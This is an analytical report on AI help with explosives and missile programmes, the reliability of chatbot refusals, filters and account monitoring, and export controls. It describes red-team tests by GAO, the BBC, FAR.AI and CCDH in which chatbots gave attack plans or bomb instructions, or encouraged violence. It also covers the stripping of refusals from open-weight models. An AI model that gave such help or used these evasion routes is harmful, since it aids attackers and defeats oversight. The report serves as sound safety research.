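The armed groups with the most capable missiles seem to have had help from a state. *The Growing Appeal of Missiles*, published by the EU's network of non-proliferation institutes (EUNPDC), lists the Houthis in Yemen, Hezbollah in Lebanon and militias in Iraq among the armed groups that have acquired ballistic or similar missiles. Repussard writes in *The Proliferation of Ballistic Missiles to Non-State Actors* that Houthi missiles have design features and production methods consistent with Iranian ones.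 This suggests that Iran provided parts, expertise or blueprints, although Iran denies direct transfers.

A group that receives a proven missile or its main parts from abroad does not have to design an engine, and foreign specialists can pass on tacit knowledge in person. Repussard adds that the supplier also benefits, because it can see how its missiles perform against real air defences and improve the design.

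AI could still help a group like this maintain, adapt or aim what it has received. If the Yemeni case that Anthropic reported did involve the Houthis, it fits the pattern of AI helping experienced groups more than beginners.

### Launch vehicles and long-range missiles

Long-range missiles are difficult even for a state with a long-established programme. In March 2026, Iran fired two missiles at a British-American base in the Indian Ocean, nearly 2,500 miles away. One failed in flight and defenders shot down the other (Alsaker, 2026, *Iran's Diego Garcia strike shows Europe within missile range*). Two launches are too few to estimate reliability, but they show that a state can reach a new range without having a dependable weapon.

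Outside analysts explained the new range in familiar ways. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, suggested that Iran may have overcome its remaining technical problems through test flights, secret experiments or foreign help, probably from North Korea. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Iran's strike attempt on Diego Garcia reveals missile range*, one expert thought Iran might have used a modified space launch vehicle. If so, the attack would be an exception to Brockmann and Schiller's finding that nobody had used a launch vehicle directly as a missile.

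States are also the main source of the spread of missiles. SIPRI finds that states are producing and exporting missiles and armed drones much faster than before, because of current wars and because governments want to refill or enlarge their stocks. A state that can buy a finished missile has less need for AI to help design one.

Commercial space companies are another route to missile technology. A SIPRI pilot study of 84 states covered members of the Missile Technology Control Regime, states that follow its rules without being members, and states that do neither. Of the non-members, more than half had new space companies working on missile-related technology, and eight had active projects to build small launchers. These companies have the engineers, test data and equipment that a chatbot lacks. They could also use AI better than a novice could, so the two sources of help may reinforce each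 other.

How much AI could save a large programme depends on how much of the work it can do. In a hypothetical missile programme that spends 20% of its budget on design and the rest on manufacturing, testing and other staff, AI that made design free would cut the total cost by only a fifth. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth. That would require AI to make manufacturing and testing much cheaper too. States with large defence industries would be in the best position to benefit.

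AI could also help other governments find a secret programme. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technology that helps a state hide nuclear weapons work and technology that helps others detect it. Their model subtracts a detection score from a concealment score, and a result above zero would mean that a secret programme was more likely to succeed. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20, which gives −30. They chose these scores to reflect the general view that detection is ahead today, so the model does not prove that it is.

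Some researchers expect AI to improve concealment quickly until progress levels off, while detection improves in jumps, often after a crisis. The concern that detection will lag may be weaker for long-range missiles, because a country can hide design work in an office but can hardly hide a large rocket launch. A state that relied on simulation to avoid test flights would be harder to detect but would have less reason to trust its missile.

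### Misuse of satellites

People could misuse satellites without building a rocket, for example by breaking into the computers that control them or disrupting their signals. In February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers attacked a satellite internet network and cut off thousands of users across Europe. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack shows that satellite services are vulnerable, but it came before ChatGPT's release and isn't evidence of how much AI helps attackers.

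Little public research examines whether AI would make such attacks easier. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025), a survey of AI agents in cyberattacks, suggests that agents could interfere with satellite communications that lack encryption. However, the systems it cites are defensive, including one that detected attacks on a simulated or experimental satellite network 42% faster on average. The survey argues that attackers could adapt similar abilities, but it reports no test in which they did.

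No public study seems to have measured how much AI helps people attack satellite systems. RAND's test of an AI agent on hacking challenges is indirect evidence, since satellite operators depend on computers on the ground, but none of the challenges involved satellites.

Most other work studies how AI can help defend space systems or how to protect the AI itself from attack. *What is Cybersecurity in Space?* (2025) reports laboratory tests in which AI cut the time needed to detect an attack by about 40%. It cautions that satellites have little power and bandwidth for large models, and that there are few examples of attacks to train them on. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) examines the risks of putting AI on the satellites themselves. An attacker might corrupt the model's training or put malicious instructions into its inputs, and a bad decision about avoiding another satellite could cause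 a collision.

Spacecraft that can approach other spacecraft are also dual-use. A route of the kind *PLUTO* helps plan could take a repair craft to a broken satellite or a hostile craft close to a working one. Few people could misuse that help, because they would first need a spacecraft in orbit or control of someone else's. For now, those who could are mostly states and a small number of companies.

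## How well refusals and other safeguards work

AI companies have to decide in advance which questions about explosives or rockets their models should answer, without knowing who will ask. Most train their models to refuse harmful requests and add other safeguards in case the training fails. In published tests, safeguards usually stop simple requests about explosives, but determined testers have got past them in every leading chatbot they tried.

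### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. If the collection includes chemistry textbooks, the model learns chemistry, and at this stage it has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The developer then trains it on sample conversations, some of which show an assistant refusing a harmful request. Later, in preference training, the model writes several answers to the same request, people or another AI model pick the best, and training makes similar answers more likely.

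*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from each training stage of Apertus 1.5, a pair of open-weight models from Swiss public research institutions. The smaller model refused 3.6% of a set of borderline requests after training on sample conversations, 7.6% after training on problems with checkable answers, and 79.0% after preference training. Some of the requests deserved a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful.

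The model's knowledge changed much less. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks, the smaller model got 50.7% right before preference training and 53.4% after. Guessing would give about 25%. The training made the model far less likely to answer but did not reduce its knowledge, so someone who undoes the training can recover that knowledge.

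A model learns to refuse from examples, so it refuses most reliably when a request resembles them. Even perfect training could not settle some cases. If 10,000 mining engineers and ten attackers ask the same question in the same words, the model can answer all of them or none, because nothing in the text separates the two groups. The developer can only judge whether the answer would do more good than harm across everyone who asks. That depends less on the number of attackers than on how much the answer would help them. An explanation of why quarries limit blast vibration helps the engineers and is almost useless to an attacker, whereas help with repairing a particular device could be very useful to both.

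The rest of the conversation sometimes helps the model assess a request. For example, a user who describes a grudge before asking about weapons gives the model evidence about intent that the question alone would not. A stated purpose is weaker evidence because the model cannot check it.

### Safeguards outside the model

Commercial providers add filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers. An input filter checks each request and blocks it if it looks dangerous enough. An output filter does the same with the answer, which helps when an innocent-looking question leads to a dangerous reply. Both classify content, so they are no better than the main model at telling an engineer from an attacker. Stricter filters also cause more refusals of legitimate requests.

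A second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail on the same requests as the first. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and an output filter blocks 80% of harmful answers overall. If their failures were unrelated, 2% of the requests would succeed. But a request that gets past the model may well get past a filter trained on similar examples. If the filter blocked only 30% of the harmful answers this model gave, 7% of the requests would succeed.

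Account monitoring is less likely to repeat the model's mistakes, because it covers a user's behaviour over time. A reviewer can connect questions that seemed harmless on their own, and can act after the model has answered. According to an earlier GAO report, commercial developers said they monitored their models after release, and one said it restricted users who broke its rules.

Monitoring often comes too late to stop the first answer, and the company must then decide whether to call the police. OpenAI banned an account linked to the Tumbler Ridge attacker eight months before the shooting, according to AFP's *'Happy (and safe) shooting!'*. It did not tell the police, because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Eight people were killed, and the family of a girl who survived with grave injuries is suing the company. OpenAI has since said it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement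 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many referrals were justified and how many dangerous users the company missed.

A provider can also route a risky request to a weaker model instead of refusing it. The weaker model can still explain the basics, so an honest user gets some help, but it is worse at the expert troubleshooting that would help an attacker most. Routing fails when the filter that identifies risky requests misses one. It also does little good where even a weak model can give an attacker enough help, which may be true of much explosives chemistry.

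The remaining option is to remove dangerous documents from the training data so that the model never learns what they contain. This works best for specialised knowledge found in only a few places, but information about explosives is spread across encyclopedias, military histories, mining handbooks and court reports. A model trained without any of these would be of little use for quarrying. A capable model might also work out some of the missing facts from general chemistry, or read them in a document that the user supplies.

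| Safeguard | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Does it protect a downloaded model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Requests that look harmful | Harmful requests that look ordinary | Until someone removes it |
| Input filter | Familiar kinds of dangerous request | Requests that are dangerous only because of the answer | No |
| Output filter | Dangerous text, whatever the question was | Help that looks ordinary out of context | No |
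| Account monitoring | Patterns across many conversations | The first request from a new user | No |
| Routing to a weaker model | Risky requests that need expert help | Anything the weaker model can answer | No |
| Removing training data | Rare, specialised knowledge | Common knowledge and documents the user supplies | Largely |

### Simple questions about terrorism

The broadest public test of refusals on this subject is the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which Tech Against Terrorism published in July 2026. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) describes the method. The testers listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism and tried 26 of them on 27 models, 23 of which were open-weight. Each request was a single question, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal. Some requests stated a harmful purpose, some a legitimate one, and some none.

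The nearly 2,500 graded responses include about 92 from each model, but only three or four of those are on each kind of misuse. The averages across all the models are therefore much more reliable than a comparison of two models on one kind of misuse.

The models fully refused in 57% of responses. Two of the 27 models had their safeguards removed and hardly ever refused, so the average for the other 25 was probably about 61%. Another 15% of responses began with a refusal but then supplied the content. A grader who read only the first line would have counted these as refusals, raising the rate to 72%.

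The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection or using AI agents to plan and run operations. Hadley thinks developers trained their models on the questions they expected. That fits how models learn to refuse, but it may not be the whole explanation. Advice on avoiding detection overlaps heavily with ordinary privacy advice, so a model that consistently refused to give it would also refuse to help journalists and people hiding from violent partners.

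When the testers changed only the stated reason for a request, compliance varied between 17% and 42%. Hadley sees this as a structural weakness, because the models relied on a claim they couldn't check. Some of the difference is reasonable, since a model should be less helpful to someone who states a plan to hurt people. But if an answer is too dangerous to give to a stranger, a model should refuse whatever reason the stranger gives.

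The benchmark also compared the models with a search engine. An AI agent ran web searches for the same requests and gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and the testers graded the difference. Fifteen models gave at least one answer about CBRNE weapons that went beyond the search results, and nine gave answers that were accurate and detailed enough to act on. This partly answers the objection that everything is already online. However, "at least one" is a low threshold, since a model with a 5% chance of giving such an answer to each request would do so at least once in 20 requests about 64% of the time.

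Tech Against Terrorism ranked Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, as safest, and put the two stripped models and two made by Mistral at the bottom. Falcon3's rank is further evidence that open-weight models do not necessarily have weak safeguards.

Hadley describes all the benchmark's figures as lower bounds, because real users can rephrase a question and try again. That is a fair description of the models' willingness to help, but less clearly of the harm that would follow, since nobody tried to use the answers.

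### Conversations with supposed teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit, worked with CNN on a test that gave chatbots more warning. In November and December 2025, researchers posing as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland discussed violent attacks with ten chatbots, using 18 scenarios, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*.

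Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97% of the time. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more often than they helped, and Claude also tried to discourage violence in 76% of its responses. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reprints one refusal in which the chatbot explained that the user's questions had formed a clear and worrying pattern. A benchmark made up of single questions cannot test whether a chatbot notices such a pattern.

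The study is better evidence about whether chatbots notice warning signs than about uplift. The help it counted included maps, which a teenager could find without AI, so Perplexity's 100% does not mean it made the imaginary attackers much more capable. Engadget reports that Character.AI encouraged violence seven times, which is worrying because it could strengthen a user's intent even without adding technical knowledge.

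The chatbots behaved so differently in the same scenarios that much of the help was clearly avoidable. Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, went further, calling the risk "entirely preventable" and citing Claude as proof. The results don't establish that, because the supposed teenagers did not try very hard to hide what they wanted. Meta and Microsoft said they had made fixes, Google and OpenAI said they had already introduced newer models, and Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers.

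### Determined testers

In covert tests in spring 2026, GAO investigators got attack plans from all four chatbots they tested by persisting, each in less than 12 hours. Bot Mutiny reports that the investigators picked the four most widely used chatbots, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios. Two produced plans for attacks with explosives, and the other two produced plans for attacks on infrastructure.

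GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that safeguards on all four chatbots triggered responses that included refusing, removing information and suspending accounts, but investigators got past them every time with common techniques. Experts found some errors about the surroundings in the resulting plans, but the investigators still judged the plans viable.

Four successes in four attempts show that a professional investigator can defeat these safeguards, but four attempts are too few to estimate the success rate. If the true rate were 50%, all four attempts would still succeed about 6% of the time. The results also can't be used to rank the companies, because the test used only one scenario per chatbot.

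GAO concedes that the information was not new, but says the chatbots combined it into workable plans in hours instead of the weeks or months this would otherwise take. The best way to test that claimed uplift would have been to compare the results with those of a second team working without AI. GAO's summary doesn't mention such a team, so the "weeks or months" figure is best read as an estimate.

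The companies disputed little in the replies Mascaro quotes. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it could not verify the findings. Google said the tests had used earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

The BBC tested whether a chatbot's instructions worked. In April 2026, it got past the safeguards of versions of Grok and Gemini and obtained detailed instructions for an explosive device (Faisal, 2026, *BBC Investigation*). A licensed specialist then built the device and detonated it at a controlled site. *BBC safety probe finds AI chatbots give bomb-making instructions* (2026) reports that Gareth Collett, a former head of bomb disposal in the British army, also judged the instructions credible.

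The BBC's test is stronger evidence of accuracy than an expert's opinion of a text, because instructions can read well and still fail. But it provides very little evidence of what a novice could do. The specialist had legal access to materials, a safe place to work and years of practice, and may have filled gaps in the instructions without noticing them. The novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues often could not tell when a model had given them the wrong advice. The specialist could presumably also have built a device from a printed manual, so the test does not show how much the chatbots added.

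Google told the BBC that the tested model was no longer available and that its latest updates blocked known ways around the safeguards. Grok's owner did not respond. When the BBC repeated its test four months later, most of the models refused. But in October FAR.AI, a Californian company that tests AI safety, got detailed instructions from many models, again including versions of Grok and Gemini. Its techniques were similar to the earlier ones, so the fixes had apparently been narrow.

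Even a narrow repair has some value, since an attacker who relied on the old technique in August would probably have failed. That value depends on how long each gap stays open. If a company closes gaps within days, an attacker needs skill or luck to find a new one, but if a gap lasts for months, anyone who reads about it can use it. The BBC's tests were too far apart to show whether days or months is more typical.

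### Why a refusal rate does not measure risk

When Tech Against Terrorism published its benchmark, it warned that "a refusal rate is not a safety rating", because a few answers can matter far more than the rest. In the following invented example, attackers send 100 requests to each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 90 | 60 |
| Answers that repeat an encyclopedia | 2 | 39 |
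| Answers that solve a problem the attacker was stuck on | 8 | 1 |

Model A gave eight times as many answers that could change the outcome of a plot, but Model B looks much worse because it answered 40 requests and Model A only ten. This might easily happen in practice if Model A were more capable. Hadley therefore wants testers to measure a model's willingness to help separately from how useful its help is.

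Users can also try again after a refusal. If a model refuses a question 80% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of getting at least one answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, after five attempts and about 89% after ten. If the model refuses 99% of the time, the chance after ten attempts is only about 10%. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that has refused a question once tends to refuse it again, but the user may learn something from each refusal. The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed had found refusals manageable.

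Account monitoring makes retrying riskier. If each refusal in the first case carried a 20% chance that the provider would close the account, the user's chance of ever getting an answer would fall from near certainty to about 56%. Each attempt would have a 0.2 probability of producing an answer and a 0.16 probability (0.8 × 0.2) of getting the account closed, and 0.2 is 56% of the total of 0.36. This is a good reason to judge a provider's safeguards together, because a refusal that only delays the user is more useful when the provider also monitors refusals.

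However, a banned user can switch to another provider. If four providers' models refused a question 99% of the time and a fifth provider's model refused it 50% of the time, the average refusal rate would be 89%. Someone who asked each model once would still have a 52% chance of getting an answer, almost entirely because of the fifth model. Even if the other four always refused, the chance would only fall to 50%.

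FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or computer attacks from each of four leading models, tested under identical conditions. Measuring the cost in money accounts for repeated attempts and lets a company see whether a new safeguard has made misuse ten times harder or only slightly harder. The test does not cover explosives. Its estimates also apply mainly to the first person who gets past a model's safeguards. If that person publishes the method, the cost could be close to zero for everyone else.

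### Open-weight models after release

Filters, monitoring and routing require a provider between the user and the model. A downloaded model has only its trained refusals, which the user can change because they are part of the weights.

The safeguards on open-weight models are often easy to remove. Hadley reports that people have stripped them from large models within days of release, and that researchers have shown they can be removed from a model with a trillion parameters. Stripped versions circulate on the same public websites as the originals, and developers cannot recall either.

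The size of the largest models offers some protection. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many to run on a home computer. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier and expects it to last only until somebody with enough servers offers a version without safeguards to anyone who opens an account. Users would leave records with the operator, but an operator willing to offer such a service might not keep them or show them to the police.

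Open-weight models tend to be weaker than the best closed ones. In a British and American government test, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American systems. A gap like that might matter a great deal for hacking or designing a guidance system, but it probably matters less for a simple bomb, because an older model may already contain all the relevant information.

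Hadley does not want to ban open-weight models, which he considers among the most valuable developments in AI. He would like developers to train refusals so deeply into a model that removing them would also ruin its abilities, but no company has publicly shown how to do this. Miners and attackers use the same chemistry, so it is not obvious that anyone could separate the two uses inside the model. Removing that chemistry from the training data avoids the problem but makes the model less useful to miners.

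### What stripped models can actually do

The two models stripped of safeguards in the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Third parties had made them from open-weight models and posted them online for anyone to download.

Xu and colleagues, the developers of Apertus 1.5, reached a much more reassuring conclusion in October 2026. Before releasing their models, they removed the models' refusals and tested them. The tests assumed a moderately sophisticated attacker trying to make a weapon at home, and left out biological and nuclear weapons because these need equipment or components that such an attacker could not easily get. The modified models produced realistic-looking recipes for weapons, a category that included explosives. But the developers judged that none of the recipes contained enough information to make a weapon at home and that none went beyond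 what was already on the web. In a separate set of tests on military and other dual-use knowledge, the modified models gave no useful information.

Both sets of results could be correct, because the benchmark measured how often its stripped models complied with requests, while the Apertus team assessed whether the answers would have been useful. A model that answers every question with confident nonsense has a compliance rate of 100% but provides no uplift.

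The models may also differ in ability. Apertus comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and Xu and colleagues describe it as medium-sized. An outside security company found it significantly less useful for hacking than other common open-weight models. The two versions scored 53% and 57% on the multiple-choice test WMDP, about twice what guessing would give, which suggests they know something about dangerous subjects but much less than an expert. Choosing the right answer is also easier than writing complete instructions.

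Alternatively, removing the refusals may have damaged the models. Hadley notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. Xu and colleagues blame the missing information in the recipes on "concept collapse", which seems to mean that the model merges ideas it should keep separate. More careful removal might produce better answers if the stripping caused this collapse, but would not help if the collapse was already there.

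The training data could also have played a part. The Apertus team used only openly available material, respected website owners' opt-outs and excluded documents with restrictive licences. They did this for legal and ethical reasons, but it may have removed some specialised technical writing. That loss is unlikely to matter much for explosives, which openly available sources cover well.

Finally, the testers had different interests. Tech Against Terrorism campaigns for stronger safeguards, whereas the Apertus team was deciding whether to release its own models. The team also gave early access to Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's centre for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, which was a sensible precaution against judging its own models too leniently. The team's conclusions still apply only to the cases it examined, and a chemist might easily fill in a missing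 detail that makes a recipe useless to a novice.

The quickest way to explain the disagreement would be to give both groups' stripped models the same requests and have the same experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. In July, Hadley knew of no developer of a major open-weight model that had published an attempt to remove that model's safeguards. The Apertus team has now published one, but its result may not hold for a model like Kimi K3, which has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

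## What research policy, export controls and criminal law cover

When a model's safeguards fail, the law can still apply to the people who use it, the shops that sell them materials and the engineers who work for foreign missile programmes. Most of these rules predate chatbots, and they treat explosives and rocketry very differently from biology. Biology is the only field in which a general US policy makes scientists consider, before an experiment begins, whether its results would be too dangerous.

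### Research policy is mostly about biology

In May 2024, the Biden administration issued a policy that combined oversight of "dual-use research of concern" with oversight of research on pathogens that could cause a pandemic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, universities and other institutions had prepared to follow it from 6 May 2025. On 5 May, an executive order gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy.

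The office missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as a government contractor, told Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out in July 2026, more than ten months late.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways. It also bans funding for life sciences research involving countries or institutions of concern. An independent panel reviews borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of those that applicants said raised no such concern. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy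 on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies were based on a limited list of pathogens, while this one is based on the possible consequences of the research.

The policy counts those consequences only if the research is biological. It defines life sciences research as the study or use of "living organisms, viruses, or their products", as quoted on the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* page. A study of detonation or rocket guidance therefore falls outside the policy, however dangerous its results might be.

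Even in biology, the policy mostly does not restrict AI. Scientists may use software to design a new biological agent unless the work involves an entity of concern, but the restrictions apply once they propose to make the agent. The science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology. Nextgov/FCW's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy mentions the risks of AI but does not ban its use in hazardous projects.

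It is too early to know whether the policy works, because federal agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue their own guidance. It can keep publicly funded laboratories from creating dangerous agents and the related know-how. It has little power over privately funded institutions, which the U.S. Government policy only encourages to adopt similar procedures, and none over attackers who don't seek public funding.

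### Secrecy and licences for explosives and rockets

When a university chemist studies how explosives age, a military sponsor may classify the results, inspectors check how the laboratory stores its samples, and export rules may limit what the chemist can share with foreign colleagues. But no government-wide policy requires the chemist to consider whether the published paper could help a bomber.

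Governments can classify their own weapons research, but they have much less power over private authors. The "born secret" rule at issue in the Progressive case covers only nuclear weapons. Someone who works out a fact about conventional explosives from public sources can normally publish it.

Licensing controls what people do with the knowledge. American buyers of commercial explosives need a federal licence or permit, which involves a background check. Companies need a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch a large rocket. These rules make it harder to obtain factory-made explosives and practically impossible to launch a large rocket legally without the government knowing. They do much less to stop someone from making a small device at home.

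### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime, which began in 1987, is a voluntary agreement under which each member state licenses its own exports. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, the regime's top category includes complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres. Members apply a "strong presumption" against exporting them. Satellite launchers are in this category because it is based on a vehicle's capability rather than its intended use.

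The United States has loosened its application of the regime twice since the start of 2025. In January 2025, President Biden signed a memorandum that eased exports to "certain [U.S.] partners with strong export control systems", as the Arms Control Association's *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls* (2025) reports. Officials now consider launch vehicle technology for vetted partners' space programmes case by case. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Guidance for Missile Technology Exports*, the memorandum kept the general policy of not helping states outside the regime acquire large military missiles.

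In September 2025, the Trump administration began reviewing exports of large military drones as it does those of fighter aircraft, ending the presumption that drone exports would be denied. CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* calls this a modest change and argues for more radical reform, on the grounds that American missiles and drones in the right hands improve security. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025) notes that others want to keep the existing standards, which are "widely regarded as effective".

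Supporters' best-known evidence is the Condor II, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with foreign partners in the 1980s. Argentina abandoned it in the early 1990s, partly because the regime's members had made the technology harder to buy, and partly because of American pressure and the project's cost. The regime has worked less well against suppliers that never joined. Iran is outside the regime, and the Houthi missiles that Repussard examined had Iranian features.

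The regime mainly restricts the equipment and foreign expertise that states and large armed groups can get. Whether the controls also apply to a chatbot's answers depends on how each member's law treats information.

### Technical data and its exemptions

In the United States, two sets of rules control exports of technical information. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items on the US Munitions List, including missiles, large rockets and many explosives. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover most dual-use items.

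Under ITAR, technical data means information required to design, make, operate, repair or modify a defence article, which is an item on the Munitions List. The definition, in the eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, excludes general principles of science, mathematics and engineering "commonly taught in schools, colleges, and universities", general descriptions of military systems, and anything in the public domain.

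"Public domain" has a narrower meaning under ITAR than in ordinary speech. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* reproduces the list of channels that count, such as bookshops, open subscriptions, public libraries and patents. The EAR use a broader test. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), information counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example through posts on public websites. Someone who copies a fact from an internet forum may therefore have a clearer exemption under the EAR than under ITAR.

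The EAR also exempt the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publication for commercial or national security reasons. This gives universities an incentive to keep their work open, even when secrecy might make dangerous research safer, because secrecy would bring the work under export control.

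One exception to the rule on published information covers printable guns. A computer file that a machine can use directly to make a firearm, or its main part, remains subject to export controls even after somebody posts it online. The officials who wrote the exception evidently distinguished information that a person must interpret from a file that a machine can follow. AI answers can fall anywhere between the two.

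### A textbook answer and a foreign rocket

A harmless question about parachutes shows where the exemptions from export controls become uncertain. A load under a parachute soon settles at the speed where air resistance balances its weight. That speed is proportional to the square root of the ratio of weight to parachute area, so doubling the area cuts the speed by about 29%. If a student abroad asks an American chatbot to explain this, export controls don't restrict the answer, because it is a general principle taught in schools and published in textbooks.

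Suppose a foreign company is building a research rocket large enough to be on the Munitions List. One of its engineers tells the chatbot that the instruments land at 10 metres per second but can survive only 7. The chatbot replies that the parachute needs about twice its present area. It has applied a textbook principle to produce an answer for this rocket that no textbook contains.

That answer might count as technical data, since it helps to design a defence article. A lawyer for the AI company could argue that applying a school formula to two numbers does not produce technical data. The regulations do not specify how much tailoring it takes for a general principle to lose its exemption.

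The rule on "defense services" is a greater problem for the company. The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines the term to include helping foreign persons, in the United States or abroad, design or develop defence articles. An American must get approval before providing such a service, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *22 CFR Part 124* applies this requirement even when all the information relied upon "is in the public domain". The same words appear in an official copy of *ITAR Part 124* from 2012, so the rule was not written with chatbots in mind. On a plain reading, an American consultant who did the parachute calculation for the foreign company would need approval, even if the calculation relied only on a school textbook.

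It is unsettled whether an AI company provides a defence service when its chatbot gives the same answer. The foreign engineer gets the same help, and the company has chosen to sell it. But nobody at the company knew about the rocket, and the approval process is designed for agreements that an American has negotiated with a known customer.

The EAR might be more lenient if the rocket were a less sensitive item under Commerce's control. They focus on the information itself and have no general equivalent of the defence service rule, although they do restrict Americans from knowingly supporting certain foreign missile programmes. Older guidance suggests that teaching can still fall under them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011) explained that a university could teach foreign students a chip design course listed in its catalogue without a licence, but that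 a company's proprietary course on machine tools came under the EAR. Commerce has since rewritten these rules, so the guidance only hints at how officials might view a commercial chatbot that teaches.

### What lawyers and regulators have said about AI answers

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law clearly covers AI answers, because the definitions depend on the information itself, not who or what produced it. It argues that the exemptions may fail because a model can combine public facts into something nobody has published, some of its sources may not meet ITAR's narrow test, and a reply to one user is not a publication. For closed models, it identifies the company that developed and deployed the model as the most likely exporter. Civil penalties do not require fault, so a company might be liable even if the user tricked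 the model.

The article also describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute and an export control specialist asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so some of the information may have been wrong. The results show that companies have a legal problem today, but are weaker evidence of how much a foreign weapons programme would gain.

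An AI company cannot easily comply with export controls by checking each answer. A specialist may need hours to classify one piece of information, and the result depends on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Refusing every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would make the model useless for much ordinary engineering. A Just Security article recommends that the government set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones elsewhere, considering what foreign models already provide. When the article appeared, neither the State Department nor the Commerce Department had issued authoritative guidance.

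US export controls on AI began in October 2022 with advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department extended controls to whole models, telling Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. The concern was hacking, not missiles or bombs. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the controls on the models on 30 June, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

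The episode left the parachute question open. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the user never sees the weights or source code and Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside the EAR. It also mentions a theory raised by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, that each answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to develop a controlled item. But the June letter named the models and no particular answers. A customer sued over the order on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later.

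The June order shows that the government can cut off access to a hosted model within hours, but only by cutting off almost everyone. The government has much less power over open-weight models. Lawfare, a legal website, notes that the Chinese company Z.ai released one the day after the order. Weights that anyone can download probably also fall under the EAR's exemption for published software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is something physical to track. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work at the right chokepoints.

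The US Commerce Department seems to be moving towards controls on physical infrastructure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. It formally rescinds the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended controls to some model weights but was never enforced. The new rule may slow the training of powerful foreign models, but it does not address models that can already explain explosives chemistry.

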